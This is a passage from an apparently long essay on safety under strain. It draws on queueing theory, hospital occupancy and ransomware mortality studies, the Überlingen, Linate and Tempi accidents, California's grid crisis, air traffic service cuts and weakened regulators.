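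Cook and Rasmussen think going solid makes accidents more likely, harder to foresee and harder to recover from, though they don't claim it causes them directly. Their evidence is cases that practitioners sent them, so they describe a mechanism more than they measure its effect. They give two reasons to expect hospitals to keep returning to this state. A full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients, so it may make more money. And under the law of stretched systems, which they credit to Larry Hirschhorn, when an improvement creates spare capacity, people soon take on enough work to use it up.

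### Why delay grows so fast

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why trouble appears so suddenly as a system fills up. Suppose one engineer reviews alerts from an automated monitor. Alerts arrive at an average rate of a per minute, and each takes S minutes to review on average. The load, ρ (rho), is the share of time the engineer is busy, and it equals aS.

An alert that arrives finds some number of alerts ahead of it, L on average, including the one the engineer is working on. It has to wait for all of those and then for its own review, so its average time from arrival to completion, T, is:

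T = LS + S

The number of alerts in the system also depends on how long each one stays there. If two alerts arrive every hour and each stays for three hours, there will be six on average. In general, L = aT. Putting this into the first equation gives T = aTS + S, which is the same as T = ρT + S, and therefore:

T = S / (1 − ρ)

At 80% load, an alert takes S / 0.2, or five times its working time. At 95% load it takes S / 0.05, or 20 times. For a ten-minute review:

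| Load | Average time from arrival to completion |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 50 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 99% | 16 hours 40 minutes |

Suppose the engineer is 80% busy and then starts working 15% more slowly, perhaps because an experienced colleague who used to answer questions has left. Each review now takes about 11.8 minutes, and the load rises to about 94%. By the same formula, the average time to complete an alert rises from 50 minutes to 200. If the engineer worked 20% more slowly, the load would reach 100% and the queue would grow without limit.

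These results assume one worker who takes alerts in order and never drops any. Alerts arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. Review times vary so much that the time already spent on a review doesn't help predict how much longer it will take. The load also has to last long enough for the queue to settle, which takes weeks of working time at 95% load, so a busy afternoon has a much smaller effect than the table suggests.

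The long delays occur because alerts arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to handle. If alerts arrived at exact intervals and each took exactly ten minutes, none would wait, even at 95% load. If they arrived at random but each took exactly ten minutes, the average at 95% load would be about 1 hour 45 minutes instead of 3 hours 20 minutes. Two engineers who share one queue and are each busy 95% of the time would average about the same, because one can start on the next alert while the other is stuck on a long one. Real alerts may also come in bursts, which makes delays longer than the formula predicts.

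The formula's most important assumption for safety is that the engineer always works at the same speed. A person with 30 alerts waiting will probably start to skim them. Skimming keeps the queue short, so a manager who watches only the waiting time sees nothing wrong while the engineer misses more. Excess load can therefore cause delays or mistakes, and the formula covers only delays.

### Deaths on crowded wards

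Hospital staff can't let patients wait indefinitely when spare capacity runs out. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2015) examined whether patients in German hospitals were more likely to die when their department was nearly full, and whether the risk rose gradually or only beyond a certain point.

The researchers expected a threshold because hospitals have several ways to absorb extra demand. Planners usually aim to fill 85% to 90% of beds on average, leaving some room for busy days. When that room runs out, managers can pay for overtime, bring in temporary staff or cancel non-urgent operations. Doctors and nurses can also work harder for a while and concentrate on the sickest patients. Once all these options are exhausted, staff begin to cut corners even with very sick patients, and stress impairs their memory and attention. The curve from the queue formula rises smoothly,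 without a threshold, so the idea of a tipping point depends on this account of how people respond.

Kuntz and colleagues started with about 1.4 million hospital stays from 2004 and 2005 and selected patients who had heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke, bleeding in the digestive tract or a hip fracture requiring a replacement, all of which are dangerous. This left 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 hospitals. The researchers counted the patients in each department every midnight. Earlier studies had mostly used the occupancy of the whole hospital, which can be moderate even when one ward is packed.

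The estimated risk of death in the first seven days was unaffected by occupancy up to 92.5% and rose quickly above that. About 17% of patients experienced occupancy above the threshold, and among them high occupancy accounted for one death in seven. Across the whole sample it accounted for 78 of 4,247 deaths, or about one in 54.

When a ward is crowded, doctors also send the healthier patients home early to free beds, so the patients who remain are sicker, and more of them would die even with perfect care. The records don't show everything that doctors consider when choosing whom to send home, so the researchers had to correct for this statistically. Their totals show how much the result depends on their model. If 78 deaths are one seventh of those among patients who experienced a very full ward, about 540 of these patients died, or 3.8%, compared with about 5.5% of the others. Without the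 correction, patients who experienced a very full ward therefore appear less likely to die. This is a poor comparison, because a patient who dies on the first day has had less time to experience a full ward, but it means that the threshold cannot be read directly from the death counts.

Because risk rises sharply only once occupancy passes a threshold, a quieter hospital can take a patient from a full one at almost no extra risk. If risk rose in a straight line, the transfer would only shift the risk from one hospital to the other. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that if nearby hospitals had pooled their beds, deaths due to high occupancy would have fallen by 34%. They also estimate that bringing in extra staff only when a department nears the threshold would save as many lives as a permanent expansion, at 43% lower cost.

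A later Swiss study, often cited as support for tipping points, supports them less than it seems to. According to Niggli's University of Basel news article, *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality*, researchers analyzed more than 1.1 million stays at 102 hospitals. For each day a patient spent in a hospital above its occupancy threshold, the risk of dying within 14 days rose by about 2%. The thresholds ranged from 42.1% to 95.9% and were lower at small hospitals.

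*INVEstigating Safety Tipping points in Swiss hospitals* (Sharma, 2021), the thesis behind the study, defined each hospital's threshold as the occupancy it exceeded on only 15% of days. Every hospital has such a threshold, whether or not anything changes at that point, and a hospital that is usually half empty will have a low one. The figures therefore show that patients do slightly worse on a hospital's busiest days, but not that risk jumps at a particular occupancy.

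A small hospital can be under strain with a third of its beds empty, probably because, as Niggli notes, the number of doctors and nurses stays fairly constant while the number of patients varies. Bed counts are therefore an unreliable measure of spare capacity unless one also knows how many staff are on duty. The effect in the Swiss study is much smaller than in the German one, partly because the Swiss study included all kinds of patients and the German study only those at high risk.

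Other results are mixed. Kuntz and colleagues cite a study of 39 Michigan hospitals that found more deaths among emergency patients admitted on the busiest days, and a study of heart and chest surgery patients in one US hospital that found no significant effect of bed occupancy. They think studies that ignore the threshold can miss the effect. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing if another team had found a threshold in the same place.

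### Losing capacity to ransomware

The occupancy studies share a weakness, because a ward may be full for reasons that also make patients more likely to die, such as a bad flu season. A disruption unrelated to the patients gives a cleaner test. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, studied ransomware, which is software that criminals use to lock an organization's computers and demand payment to unlock them. A hospital under attack may lose its patient records, scans and drug-dispensing machines within hours.

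It was not obvious that this would kill anyone. Economists have often found that American hospitals give patients more treatment than they need, so a week of less treatment might do little harm. In an earlier version of the paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay note that many attacks caused little or no disruption. Others were severe. During a 2022 attack on a hospital chain, emergency nurses in Silverdale, Washington, reportedly called 911 for help because they had more patients than they could care for.

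The researchers identified 74 ransomware attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 and linked them to Medicare patients' bills. According to the published abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. In-hospital deaths among patients already admitted when the attack began rose by 34–38%.

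The researchers got the second figure by comparing patients who were in the hospital when the attack began with patients admitted in the previous five weeks who had already left. The two groups would differ even without an attack, because people who stay longer tend to be sicker. So the researchers made the same comparison at similar, unattacked hospitals in the same state and subtracted the difference there from the first one. They then repeated the calculation using hospitals that criminals attacked later as the comparison group.

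Neprash and colleagues estimate that the attack raised the risk of death, which averaged about 3.7%, by 1.27 percentage points with one comparison group and 1.40 with the other. The lower estimate equals roughly 13 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients. Its margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, so it is fairly clear that the risk rose but uncertain by how much. The estimates are slightly smaller without the two largest attacks, so those two did not produce the whole effect.

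This study is the strongest evidence in the section that a sudden loss of capacity harms people, because when criminals attack has little to do with how sick a hospital's patients are. Nothing in the weeks before an attack, including the hospital's death rate, reliably predicted when it would come. But the study doesn't separate the effects of saturation from the other effects of an attack. Some patients may have died because doctors could not see an allergy or an old scan, which could happen even in a half-empty, well-staffed hospital. Patient numbers also fell during the attacks, so any saturation happened because capacity shrank faster than demand.

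Neighboring hospitals seem to have coped. They took in most of the patients who would otherwise have gone to the attacked hospitals, and deaths among the patients they already had did not clearly rise. This fits the claim that pooling helps while some hospitals still have room. It also suggests that a shock to one organization is much less dangerous than one that hits a whole region at once and leaves nobody to take the overflow.

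Studies of other sudden changes have had mixed results. McGlave and colleagues cite research that found a large rise in deaths and readmissions when hospital nurses went on strike, and another study that linked crowding from unexpected emergency admissions to more readmissions. But a study in Senegal found no decline in the quality of primary care when workloads were high. One possible reason is that primary care clinics can make patients wait, which intensive care units can rarely do.

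### Objections to resilience engineering

Resilience engineers have developed more terms than measurements. Occupancy and waiting times are easy to record, but a hospital's ability to stretch also depends on whether a retired nurse would come back for a week or the next department would lend its staff, and a manager may not find out until an emergency. Woods proposes measuring how much of a system's capacity is already in use, and engineers have begun to apply the idea to aircraft controls, where the limits are known. It is much harder to apply to a hospital or a company, and the Swiss figures show that the same occupancy can mean very different things in two hospitals.

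The theory is also hard to refute. If an organization survives a surprise, one can say it had graceful extensibility, and if it collapses, one can say it was brittle. Unless someone measured graceful extensibility beforehand, these labels only redescribe the outcome. Reason eventually accepted a similar criticism of the Swiss cheese model.

In *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (2021), Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues made what they call a first attempt to test Woods's theory, using the V250, a high-speed train for the line between Amsterdam and Brussels. The manufacturer delivered it about five years late. It entered commercial service on December 9, 2012, and the operators withdrew every train on January 17, after ice caused one to lose a base plate. The researchers coded 430 items from reports, videos and internal memos, narrowed them to 176, and compared them with the theory's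 ten general statements. Most of the patterns matched.

In one instructive match, the railway operators had little experience with high-speed trains, so they bought the V250 under a contract that made the manufacturer responsible for everything until delivery. They meant to pass on the risk, but they also lost much of their ability to monitor the design and catch problems early. The study is a weak test, though, because the researchers chose the train for its failed introduction and had no successful train for comparison. Many successful projects may have used the same kind of contract.

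A better reply to the charge that nobody can refute the theory is that it predicts harm will stay low while people still have ways to adapt and rise sharply once they run out. Analysts can check this with data from before the outcome. Kuntz and colleagues did so, and could have found a linear relationship or none. Their result supports the claim about saturation but does little to support the broader claims about initiative, learning and cooperation.

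Hollnagel distinguishes "Safety-I", which tries to prevent things from going wrong, from "Safety-II", which studies everyday work to help more things go right. Nancy Leveson, who also criticized the Swiss cheese model for treating barriers as independent, called his picture of Safety-I a caricature of what safety engineers do. In her 2020 paper *Safety-III*, she argued that a system should be designed so that it doesn't depend on its operators to rescue it. Hollnagel usually answers that Safety-II adds to the older approach and doesn't replace it.

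Leveson's position is stronger where engineers can identify the hazard in advance. At Texas City, a flare would have burned off the vapor however tired the operators were, and quick thinking in the control room would have been a poor substitute. But design helps less when an organization is short of people, or when something happens that the designers did not consider.

Woods distrusts strict rules, but standard procedures have sometimes worked well. Kuntz and colleagues mention that surgical checklists cut complications at a Dutch hospital from 27.3% to 16.7%, and that computerized prescribing cut medication errors by 81% in another study. Adaptation can also make things worse. The nitrogen workaround at Bhopal was the kind of adaptation that resilience engineers admire, yet it helped to clog the pipes and hide the final warning. Woods would call this locally adaptive and globally maladaptive,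 but that is much easier to see afterwards than while deciding whether to keep the plant running.

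## Running a system with parts of it failed

The staff at Bhopal kept the factory running by working around one fault after another. Many organizations face a smaller version of that choice every week. When something breaks, people can work around it or do less until somebody repairs it, and they usually work around it.

### Why competent people keep going

In the late 2000s Chris Johnson, the Glasgow computer scientist who warned about improvised solutions, worked with EUROCONTROL on how European air traffic control copes with failing equipment. *Scaring Engineers with Degraded Modes*, which he wrote with Kilner, describes how the team added questions about degraded modes to a safety survey, then visited a number of control organizations for several days each. They interviewed controllers, engineers and managers, held group discussions, and watched teams deal with faults. Afterward they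 ran two-day workshops for engineers in three countries.

This kind of research uncovers problems that never reach an accident report, but it can't show how common they are. The researchers looked for solutions with the people they were studying, and they admit they couldn't assume those people would stay objective. Many participants were engineers, so the findings probably lean toward engineers' complaints.

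People mostly kept damaged systems running because they saw it as their job. In *Situation Awareness, projection and the problems of degraded modes*, Johnson (2009) writes that he and his colleagues were surprised at how hard staff had worked to maintain service before the fatal collisions at Linate and Überlingen, when they could have suspended it. He compares engineers in the middle of a repair to soldiers in a US military experiment who, after night duty, had to predict whether they would fall asleep in the next two minutes. Most of those who fell asleep had not expected to. The comparison is suggestive at best, since fatigue impairs judgment in ways that being busy does not. But an engineer concentrating on a fault does have little attention left for how the repair might affect other people's work.

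Controllers had a clearer idea of what a lost backup meant. Several told Johnson and Kilner that they would accept fewer aircraft if a backup failed, even with the main system working, because they could no longer count on a second line of protection. A backup therefore lets controllers handle more traffic on an ordinary day, as well as helping in an emergency. Managers may not see it that way. EUROCONTROL's *Degraded Modes Safety for Operational Engineering* (2009) quotes an unnamed control organization whose backup could not have handled the traffic if the main system had failed. The organization did no safety assessment of the backup, on the grounds that "it isn't safety critical because it's back-up".

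### What managers don't see

Woods observed that managers rarely see skilled coping. Johnson and Kilner found several other ways the people in charge could lose sight of the danger.

Some software filters out warnings so that controllers aren't flooded with them, or automatically switches to a backup and may not alert anyone. Service continues, but if nobody repairs the failed system, the organization has a dormant failure, because it believes it has two working systems when it has only one.

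Many control organizations list the minimum equipment they need to provide a service, but a manager with enough authority can suspend the list by signing a waiver. Staff at one organization acknowledged that this could happen there, though they thought a strong safety culture kept the pressure to do so in check. Each waiver may be reasonable on its own, but the person who signs it may not know about the others.

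Organizations assessed risks when they bought or upgraded a system, but rarely when they were running it day to day with something broken. Johnson adds that engineers seldom revised the first assessment when a job turned out to be harder than expected, which in some cases made it "barely worth the paper that it was written on".

Finally, people avoided discussing degraded modes. One group of organizations called them a "taboo subject". Participants also said that many organizations were in denial, with some staff insisting that technical faults had no real effect on safety while colleagues in the same building were very worried. Fear of punishment may be part of the reason. Swiss courts gave three managers suspended prison sentences after the Überlingen collision, which gives people a reason not to record that they knew about a fault.

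Repairs also create dangers. One center had two banks of processors, and a sign on the active one warned staff not to switch it off. An engineer moved the sign to reach the backup, and a colleague then shut down the active bank by mistake. The organization then locked both banks in cages. Later the active bank developed a fault, and nobody could bring the key in time to keep the service running. The cages were a sensible defense against accidental shutdowns, but they made the fault harder to deal with.

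### The night of the Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. A control center in Zurich, run by the Swiss company Skyguide, was handling both flights. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes the events almost minute by minute. The times below are local, two hours ahead of those in the report.

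Skyguide had planned about six hours of technical work that night to redraw the sectors, the blocks into which a center divides its airspace. Night traffic was light, so this was a sensible time for it. By 11:23 p.m., however, the one controller still at work had lost the following:

| Defense | Out of action | What the controller lost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | From about 11:00 p.m. | Someone to judge how many controllers the night required |
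| Main radar processing | From 11:13 p.m. | Automatic flight labels and a visual warning of conflicts |
| Second controller | From about 11:15 p.m. | Someone to catch his mistakes |
| Direct phone lines | 11:23 to 11:34 p.m. | Calls to and from neighboring centers |
| Backup phone line | Faulty | Calls to Friedrichshafen airport |

The controller had agreed to much of this without knowing what he was giving up. He knew that the fallback radar mode required him to keep aircraft seven nautical miles apart instead of five, but not that it removed the visual warning. When a technician asked to switch off the phones, he refused because he needed them. A few minutes later a system manager on his way home asked again, promising that the lines would be back in about 15 minutes and that the backup phones would work. The controller gave in, and the lines came back about when promised, but the backup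 phones did not work.

At 11:26 the controller cleared the Boeing to climb to 36,000 feet. Four minutes later the Russian Tupolev called in at the same height on a crossing route. One early instruction to either crew would have solved the problem, but by then he was also handling a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen, which neither controller had expected when his colleague went to rest. For that approach he had to use another radio frequency and another radar screen, set to a different scale, at the next workstation. He tried to phone the airport and failed, tried a second number from his assistant and failed again, and finally asked the Airbus crew to contact the airport themselves.

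Controllers at Karlsruhe in Germany saw a conflict warning at 11:33 and tried eleven times to call Zurich without getting through. If the visual warning in Zurich had been working, it would have appeared at about the same time, two and a half minutes before the collision. When the phone lines came back, three calls from Karlsruhe rang unanswered, probably because nobody had told the Zurich controller that the phones were working again.

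The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, collision avoidance equipment on the two aircraft instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew had already begun to follow the controller and kept descending despite a copilot's questions. The controller repeated his instruction, thought he had solved the problem, and went back to the Airbus. He didn't hear the Boeing's crew report their descent, and nobody in the room heard an alarm.

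The BFU concluded that the controller's late instruction would have prevented the collision if the onboard equipment had not reacted. It also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed the onboard equipment if the controller had not spoken first. Either defense would probably have been enough alone, but they gave opposite orders, and the international rules were not clear enough about which one a crew should obey. Counting them as two separate layers would have overstated the protection.

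### Why the service didn't stop

Nobody in Zurich had a full list of what was missing. A memo listed the affected systems but didn't explain what controllers would lose, and neither controller had read it. The supervisor expected the system manager to explain the effects, but the system manager didn't mention them. Two people had stayed in the room partly to help the controller, but nobody had told him, and he took them for ordinary technicians. Skyguide's safety policy, published less than a year earlier, called for assessing changes like this one, but the office responsible for the assessments didn't know about the work.

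The controller was alone because staff shortages had cut the night shift from three controllers to two. Previously, two had worked while one rested. The custom of a long rest continued after the cut, so only one controller worked during quiet hours. Managers had known about this and tolerated it for years. Skyguide's rules for working alone required a supervisor to look in frequently, but they applied only during the day.

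Skyguide had a warning about working alone in May 2001, when the same controller let two aircraft get too close with no colleague to check him. The company spoke to him for 30 minutes and added a scale bar to the radar screens to help controllers judge distance. The scale bar was among the features missing in the fallback mode on the night of the collision. Some controllers also distrusted the company's incident reporting scheme because they thought managers might use it to punish them, so other warnings may have gone unreported.

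The BFU judged the fallback radar good enough for safe operation and thought one controller could normally have handled three aircraft. Zurich had also used a single controller at night for years without a collision, so that practice alone was only a weak sign of disaster. But the technical work removed the warnings and phone calls that would have made up for a lone controller's lapse, and nobody considered the staffing and the technical work together. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly.

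### Linate and Tempi

The worst of the gaps at Überlingen lasted minutes, but those at Linate airport in Milan lasted months or years. On October 8, 2001, in thick fog, a small Cessna taxied onto an active runway at Linate and a departing airliner hit it, killing 118 people. EUROCONTROL's brochure lists ineffective ground radar, runway lighting and stop bars, and maps that didn't match the markings on the ground. Black paint meant to cover an old taxiway line had also hidden part of a current one. Another aircraft had strayed onto the runway a day earlier. Johnson notes that the Italian investigators found it "remarkable" that nobody had improved the radar and lighting. Staff had adapted to each loss in turn, and no particular day had stood out as the time to stop.

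The Greek railways had even longer to get used to the gaps in their system. On February 28, 2023, a passenger train and a freight train collided head-on near Tempi, killing 57 people. *Rail Accident Summary* (2025), by Greece's accident investigation body, EODASAAM, says that the passenger train left Larissa at 11:05 p.m., 48 minutes late, with 352 people aboard. The freight train set off toward Larissa at almost the same time, and the two trains approached each other on the same track for about 13 minutes.

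According to Railway Gazette's report on the full investigation, the immediate cause was that the station master at Larissa ordered manual operation of the turnouts, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another, and forgot one. He could have set the train's route by an automated method that would have positioned all of them, so a broken control panel did not force him into the mistake. But the missing equipment left almost nothing to catch the mistake once he had made it.

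Investigators traced the causes back to the much earlier depletion of the state railway organization, according to Protothema's *EODASAM conclusion* (2025). During the debt crisis that began around 2010, Greek governments cut spending and moved thousands of railway workers into other public jobs. Unions said after the collision that the organization had about 750 employees, when under its own plan it should have had about 2,100. Work to restore signaling on the main line was contracted in 2014 and should have taken about two years, but it was still unfinished in 2023. No remote control center could monitor both trains, and no automatic system could brake them. Staff worked by radio and telephone, and the station master, who had qualified only weeks before, was alone at his post.

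Protothema reports that the drivers had already run on the wrong track earlier that evening, between Palaiofarsalos and Larissa. Since they had reached Larissa safely, another irregular arrangement on the next stretch may not have seemed strange to them. This could be normalization of deviance within a single journey, though the drivers died and cannot be asked.

Slides from ERA, the European Union's railway agency, help explain why the managers learned so little from years of this. Efforts to learn from incidents focused on the errors of individual front-line staff and were too shallow to bring lasting change. When every incident is attributed to somebody's mistake, managers get a list of mistakes but don't learn about the missing equipment that allowed each mistake to cause an incident.

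Tempi is one case, and austerity was not the only cause. Poor management had delayed Greek rail projects long before 2010. Other countries have run trains safely for decades by telephone and paper, usually with strict procedures and enough people to follow them. Greece had lost the equipment and much of the staff who could have compensated for its loss.

### Four ways to run a strained power grid

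Coping can work, and the best-studied example is the California electricity crisis of 2000–2001. The state had opened its electricity market to competition in 1998. Two years later power ran short, prices rose enormously, and some sellers withheld supply to push them higher. Control room operators at the California Independent System Operator had to keep the power on by matching supply to demand at every moment across most of the state's grid.

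Emery Roe and Paul Schulman, who study organizations that run critical services, observed the control room and interviewed its staff from 2001 onward. In *High Reliability Management* (2008), they describe four modes of operation, which depend on how unpredictable conditions are and how many ways the operators have of responding.

| Mode | Conditions | What operators do |
|---|---|---|
| Just in case | Predictable, many options | Keep large reserves ready |
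| Just on time | Unpredictable, many options | Combine whatever sources are available, minute by minute |
| Just for now | Unpredictable, few options | Patch each problem with whatever is left |
| Just this way | Few options, with calm imposed by order | Use emergency powers, including planned blackouts |

Operators could work in the "just in case" mode indefinitely, although idle reserves are expensive. "Just on time" took great skill but could also last a long time. "Just for now" could not, because each patch used up an option that the operators might need an hour later. For example, a power line loaded to its limit to solve one shortage could not help with the next. Roe and Schulman considered this the most dangerous mode and found that operators wanted to leave it as soon as they could. One way out was "just this way", in which they cut off some customers on purpose to keep the whole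 grid from collapsing. That mode was also temporary, because the public would not tolerate blackouts for long.

In 2001 the operators ordered rolling blackouts on only a handful of days, and most customers kept their power most of the time. Roe and Schulman gave much of the credit to the control room staff, and thought the market's designers had relied on the staff's skill without realizing it.

The four modes classify what two researchers saw in one organization, and nobody has shown that they predict failures elsewhere. The crisis ended because the state bought power on long contracts, federal regulators capped prices, and customers used less. Skilled operators kept the system running while others took these steps, but the operators could not have done so indefinitely.

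Roe and Schulman's framework is still useful for comparing cases. An organization in "just for now" is in much the same position as one near saturation, but the framework also covers what the last fix made worse. Switching off the phones at Zurich removed the controller's means of getting help with everything else. Whether operators have a planned way of doing less also matters. California had blackout procedures that set out who would lose power and in what order. The Zurich center had nothing comparable for a night when one controller had too much to do.

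### Cutting service to match capacity

US air traffic control has twice deliberately reduced its operations after a shock. According to Vaughan, by the late 1970s controllers were short-staffed and working overtime on old, flawed equipment. On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 of them went on strike, and President Reagan fired those who did not return. The number fired is usually given as a little over 11,000, though Vaughan puts it above 14,000.

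The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, had prepared for a strike. It required airlines to cancel about half of their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports, and it staffed the control rooms with supervisors, controllers who had stayed at work and several hundred from the military. Traffic soon recovered to roughly three quarters of normal, and some limits lasted about two years. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, examined the system that autumn and judged it safe but worried about fatigue among those who remained.

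The Board's worry makes sense, because a cut in service helps only as far as it matches the loss of capacity. Suppose an organization loses 40% of its staff and reduces its service by 25%. Each remaining person then has 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25 times as much work as before. The public sees a large cut and assumes that the organization is being careful, even though its staff are more stretched than they were before the losses.

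The second case came during the US government shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, when controllers had to work without pay and a growing number stayed away. The FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports, starting with 4% on November 7 and rising to a planned 10%. It stopped at 6% when the shutdown ended on November 12 and controllers came back, and it lifted the limits on November 17. On some days airlines cancelled many more flights than the order required, because local shortages forced the FAA to slow traffic further.

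Neither episode led to a major accident that investigators blamed on too few controllers. That is reassuring but weak evidence, because a few weeks or even months of slightly higher risk would almost always pass without a crash. The queue calculation is a better argument for the cuts, because even a small reduction in demand gives people in a nearly full system time to notice their own mistakes.

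After the 1981 cuts, the FAA hired thousands of new controllers within a few years. People hired around the same time tend to retire around the same time, and this group's retirements in the 2000s added to the shortage that Vaughan found at Boston. An organization can get through the months after a shock safely and still create a latent condition that lasts for decades.

### Deciding before the failure

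Both of these cuts were emergency decisions by senior officials. For single aircraft, airlines use a more routine method, the minimum equipment list. It names the items that may be broken at takeoff, with conditions and a time limit for each. For example, according to the BFU report, an airliner could fly for up to 10 days with its collision avoidance equipment out of order. If an essential item that is not on the list is broken, the aircraft stays on the ground.

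The main advantage is that somebody decides in advance, without the pressure of a delayed flight and 150 impatient passengers. The captain doesn't have to prove that a flight would be dangerous or argue with a manager. The time limit also keeps a temporary gap from becoming normal, as the gaps did at Linate.

Such lists are harder to write for air traffic control. Johnson and Kilner found that one organization's list included equipment that its neighbors had never owned. Some organizations linked the amount of traffic they would accept to the systems that were working, but most European states had not formalized this and left it to experienced managers. A list that treats each item separately can also miss a dangerous combination. The Zurich center might have passed separate checks of its radar mode, phone lines and night staffing. It needed a rule for when all three were reduced at once,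 which would have required the list to cover staff as well as equipment.

EUROCONTROL recommends a lighter tool, borrowed from the military: a short form on which engineers assess the risk before they touch a piece of equipment. Its questions include whether everyone affected knows about the work and whether the backup is available. Engineers at the workshops liked the form, but nobody had measured whether it prevented accidents, and it is easy to fill in from habit.

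Vaughan's comparison with NASA suggests that organizations could also let the people doing the work reduce their own workload. A US controller who has too many aircraft can refuse to take another by answering "unable", and the neighboring controller then has to hold the plane. This happens often and causes arguments, but each refusal causes a delay of only a few minutes. Refusing was much harder at NASA, where a delay required clear proof of danger, and people save such difficult refusals for cases they can prove.

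The right to refuse is of little use to someone who doesn't realize he needs it. The Zurich controller could have called his colleague back from the lounge, but he thought he was coping. The BFU also suspected he would have found it hard to interrupt a colleague's rest. Controllers who are used to working alone at night may be slow to notice that a particular night is different. Fixed limits are better for dangers that people can foresee, and the right to refuse is better for those they can't, so it is reasonable to want both.

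Cutting service can also be dangerous. Some passengers who lose a flight will drive instead, and driving is far more dangerous per mile. A hospital that closes makes patients travel farther, and a blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment at home. The case for cutting service is strongest where stopping is quick and causes little disruption, such as holding a train at a station until a second person has checked its route. It is weaker where people need the service urgently and have no alternative.

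Cuts have an advantage over coping because outsiders notice them. Nobody outside Zurich knew that one controller was watching the whole sky at night, but in November 2025 passengers and politicians could see from the cancelled flights that the system was short of people. Visible cuts also create suspicion. Critics accused the government of using the cancellations to pressure its opponents in Congress, and outsiders had no good way to check because officials did not publish the safety data behind the order at the time. An organization that wants people to accept its cuts would do better to publish its limits, and the figures that trigger them, in advance.

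## What happens when inspectors and regulators are weakened

Most hazardous work happens out of public view, so outsiders usually depend on a regulator to notice when an organization has lost too many of its defenses. A regulator is a defense too, and it has latent conditions of its own. It may have vacant posts, lose its experts, fall behind on inspections, or know little beyond what the companies it oversees report.

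### How a weakened regulator misses a fault

Suppose a safety valve at a chemical plant has stuck shut. An inspector will find it only if somebody visits, the fault shows up in whatever the visitor examines, and the visitor recognizes it:

chance of finding the fault = chance of a visit × chance that the fault is visible × chance that the inspector recognizes it

Each chance on the right assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chances can be multiplied. If the plant has an even chance of a visit this year and the other two chances are 80%, the result is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. If each of the three falls by a quarter, the result is 0.375 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.135, so the regulator finds the valve about one time in seven instead of one in three.

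When inspector posts are vacant or inspections lapse, faults stay hidden for longer, as they do in a fire alarm that nobody tests. Inspectors are also less likely to notice faults when they rely on the company's information. An inspector who only reads a plant's maintenance log will learn about a faulty valve only if the plant has already found the problem.

When a regulator loses expertise, its inspectors are less likely to recognize a fault. This loss is the hardest to notice, because a regulator that replaces ten veterans with ten recruits has the same number of staff and can carry out the same number of inspections. Vacancies at the top may also leave a known fault unrepaired for months if nobody has the authority to order a repair.

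The formula leaves out the faults that inspections can prevent before an inspector arrives. Managers who expect a visit have a reason to keep their equipment in order.

### Power plants during a government shutdown

From December 22, 2018, to January 25, 2019, part of the US government shut down because politicians had not agreed on its funding. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent home about 95% of its staff, including nearly all its pollution inspectors, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown*. Ruohao Zhang, Huan Li and Neha Khanna used the 35-day shutdown to study how coal-fired power plants behave when inspectors are away. The plants had not caused the shutdown, so if their pollution changed in exactly those weeks, the missing inspectors are a likely reason.

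The study combined six years of data on air quality, emissions, power production and weather for about 200 plants. One of the researchers writes in The Invading Sea (2025) that particle pollution was 15% to 20% higher during the shutdown than in the same period of the previous five years. Pollution fell back when the inspectors returned.

The most convincing evidence comes from comparing different pollutants from the same plants. Sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which coal plants also emit, did not rise. Smokestack sensors measure these gases continuously and send the results to the EPA automatically, as E&E News' *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped* explains, and they kept running during the shutdown. Particle checks depend on people who collect samples and visit plants, and that work stopped. If the plants had simply burned more coal, the gases would probably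 have risen as well. The researchers also accounted for the weather and for dirtier types of coal. Zhang concluded that the plants must have temporarily changed how they ran their smoke-cleaning equipment, according to Planet Detroit (2025).

Nobody saw an operator turn that equipment down, so this conclusion rests on ruling out other explanations. The figure for particles is also less certain than the figures for the gases, because nobody measures particles continuously, and some of the data came from the plants' operators. The effect could be smaller elsewhere, because a plant saves money immediately by running its filters less, and companies have less reason to neglect a safeguard that costs nothing to leave on. The study does suggest that losing staff weakens a regulator less if it has automatic measurements.

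### Randomly chosen inspections in California

The shutdown removed nearly all federal inspectors at once. The effect of a single inspection is harder to measure because agencies send inspectors where they expect trouble. Inspected workplaces may have more injuries than others even if the inspections helped. An unusually bad year may also prompt an inspection, and the next year may be better anyway. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that, for reasons like these, ordinary comparisons can be highly inaccurate even after statistical corrections.

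California's workplace safety agency chooses some of the workplaces it inspects at random, which allows a fairer comparison with workplaces it did not choose. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared changes over time at 409 of these workplaces with changes at 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. In testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance for injured employees. The study found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, wages or sales, or made companies more likely to close.

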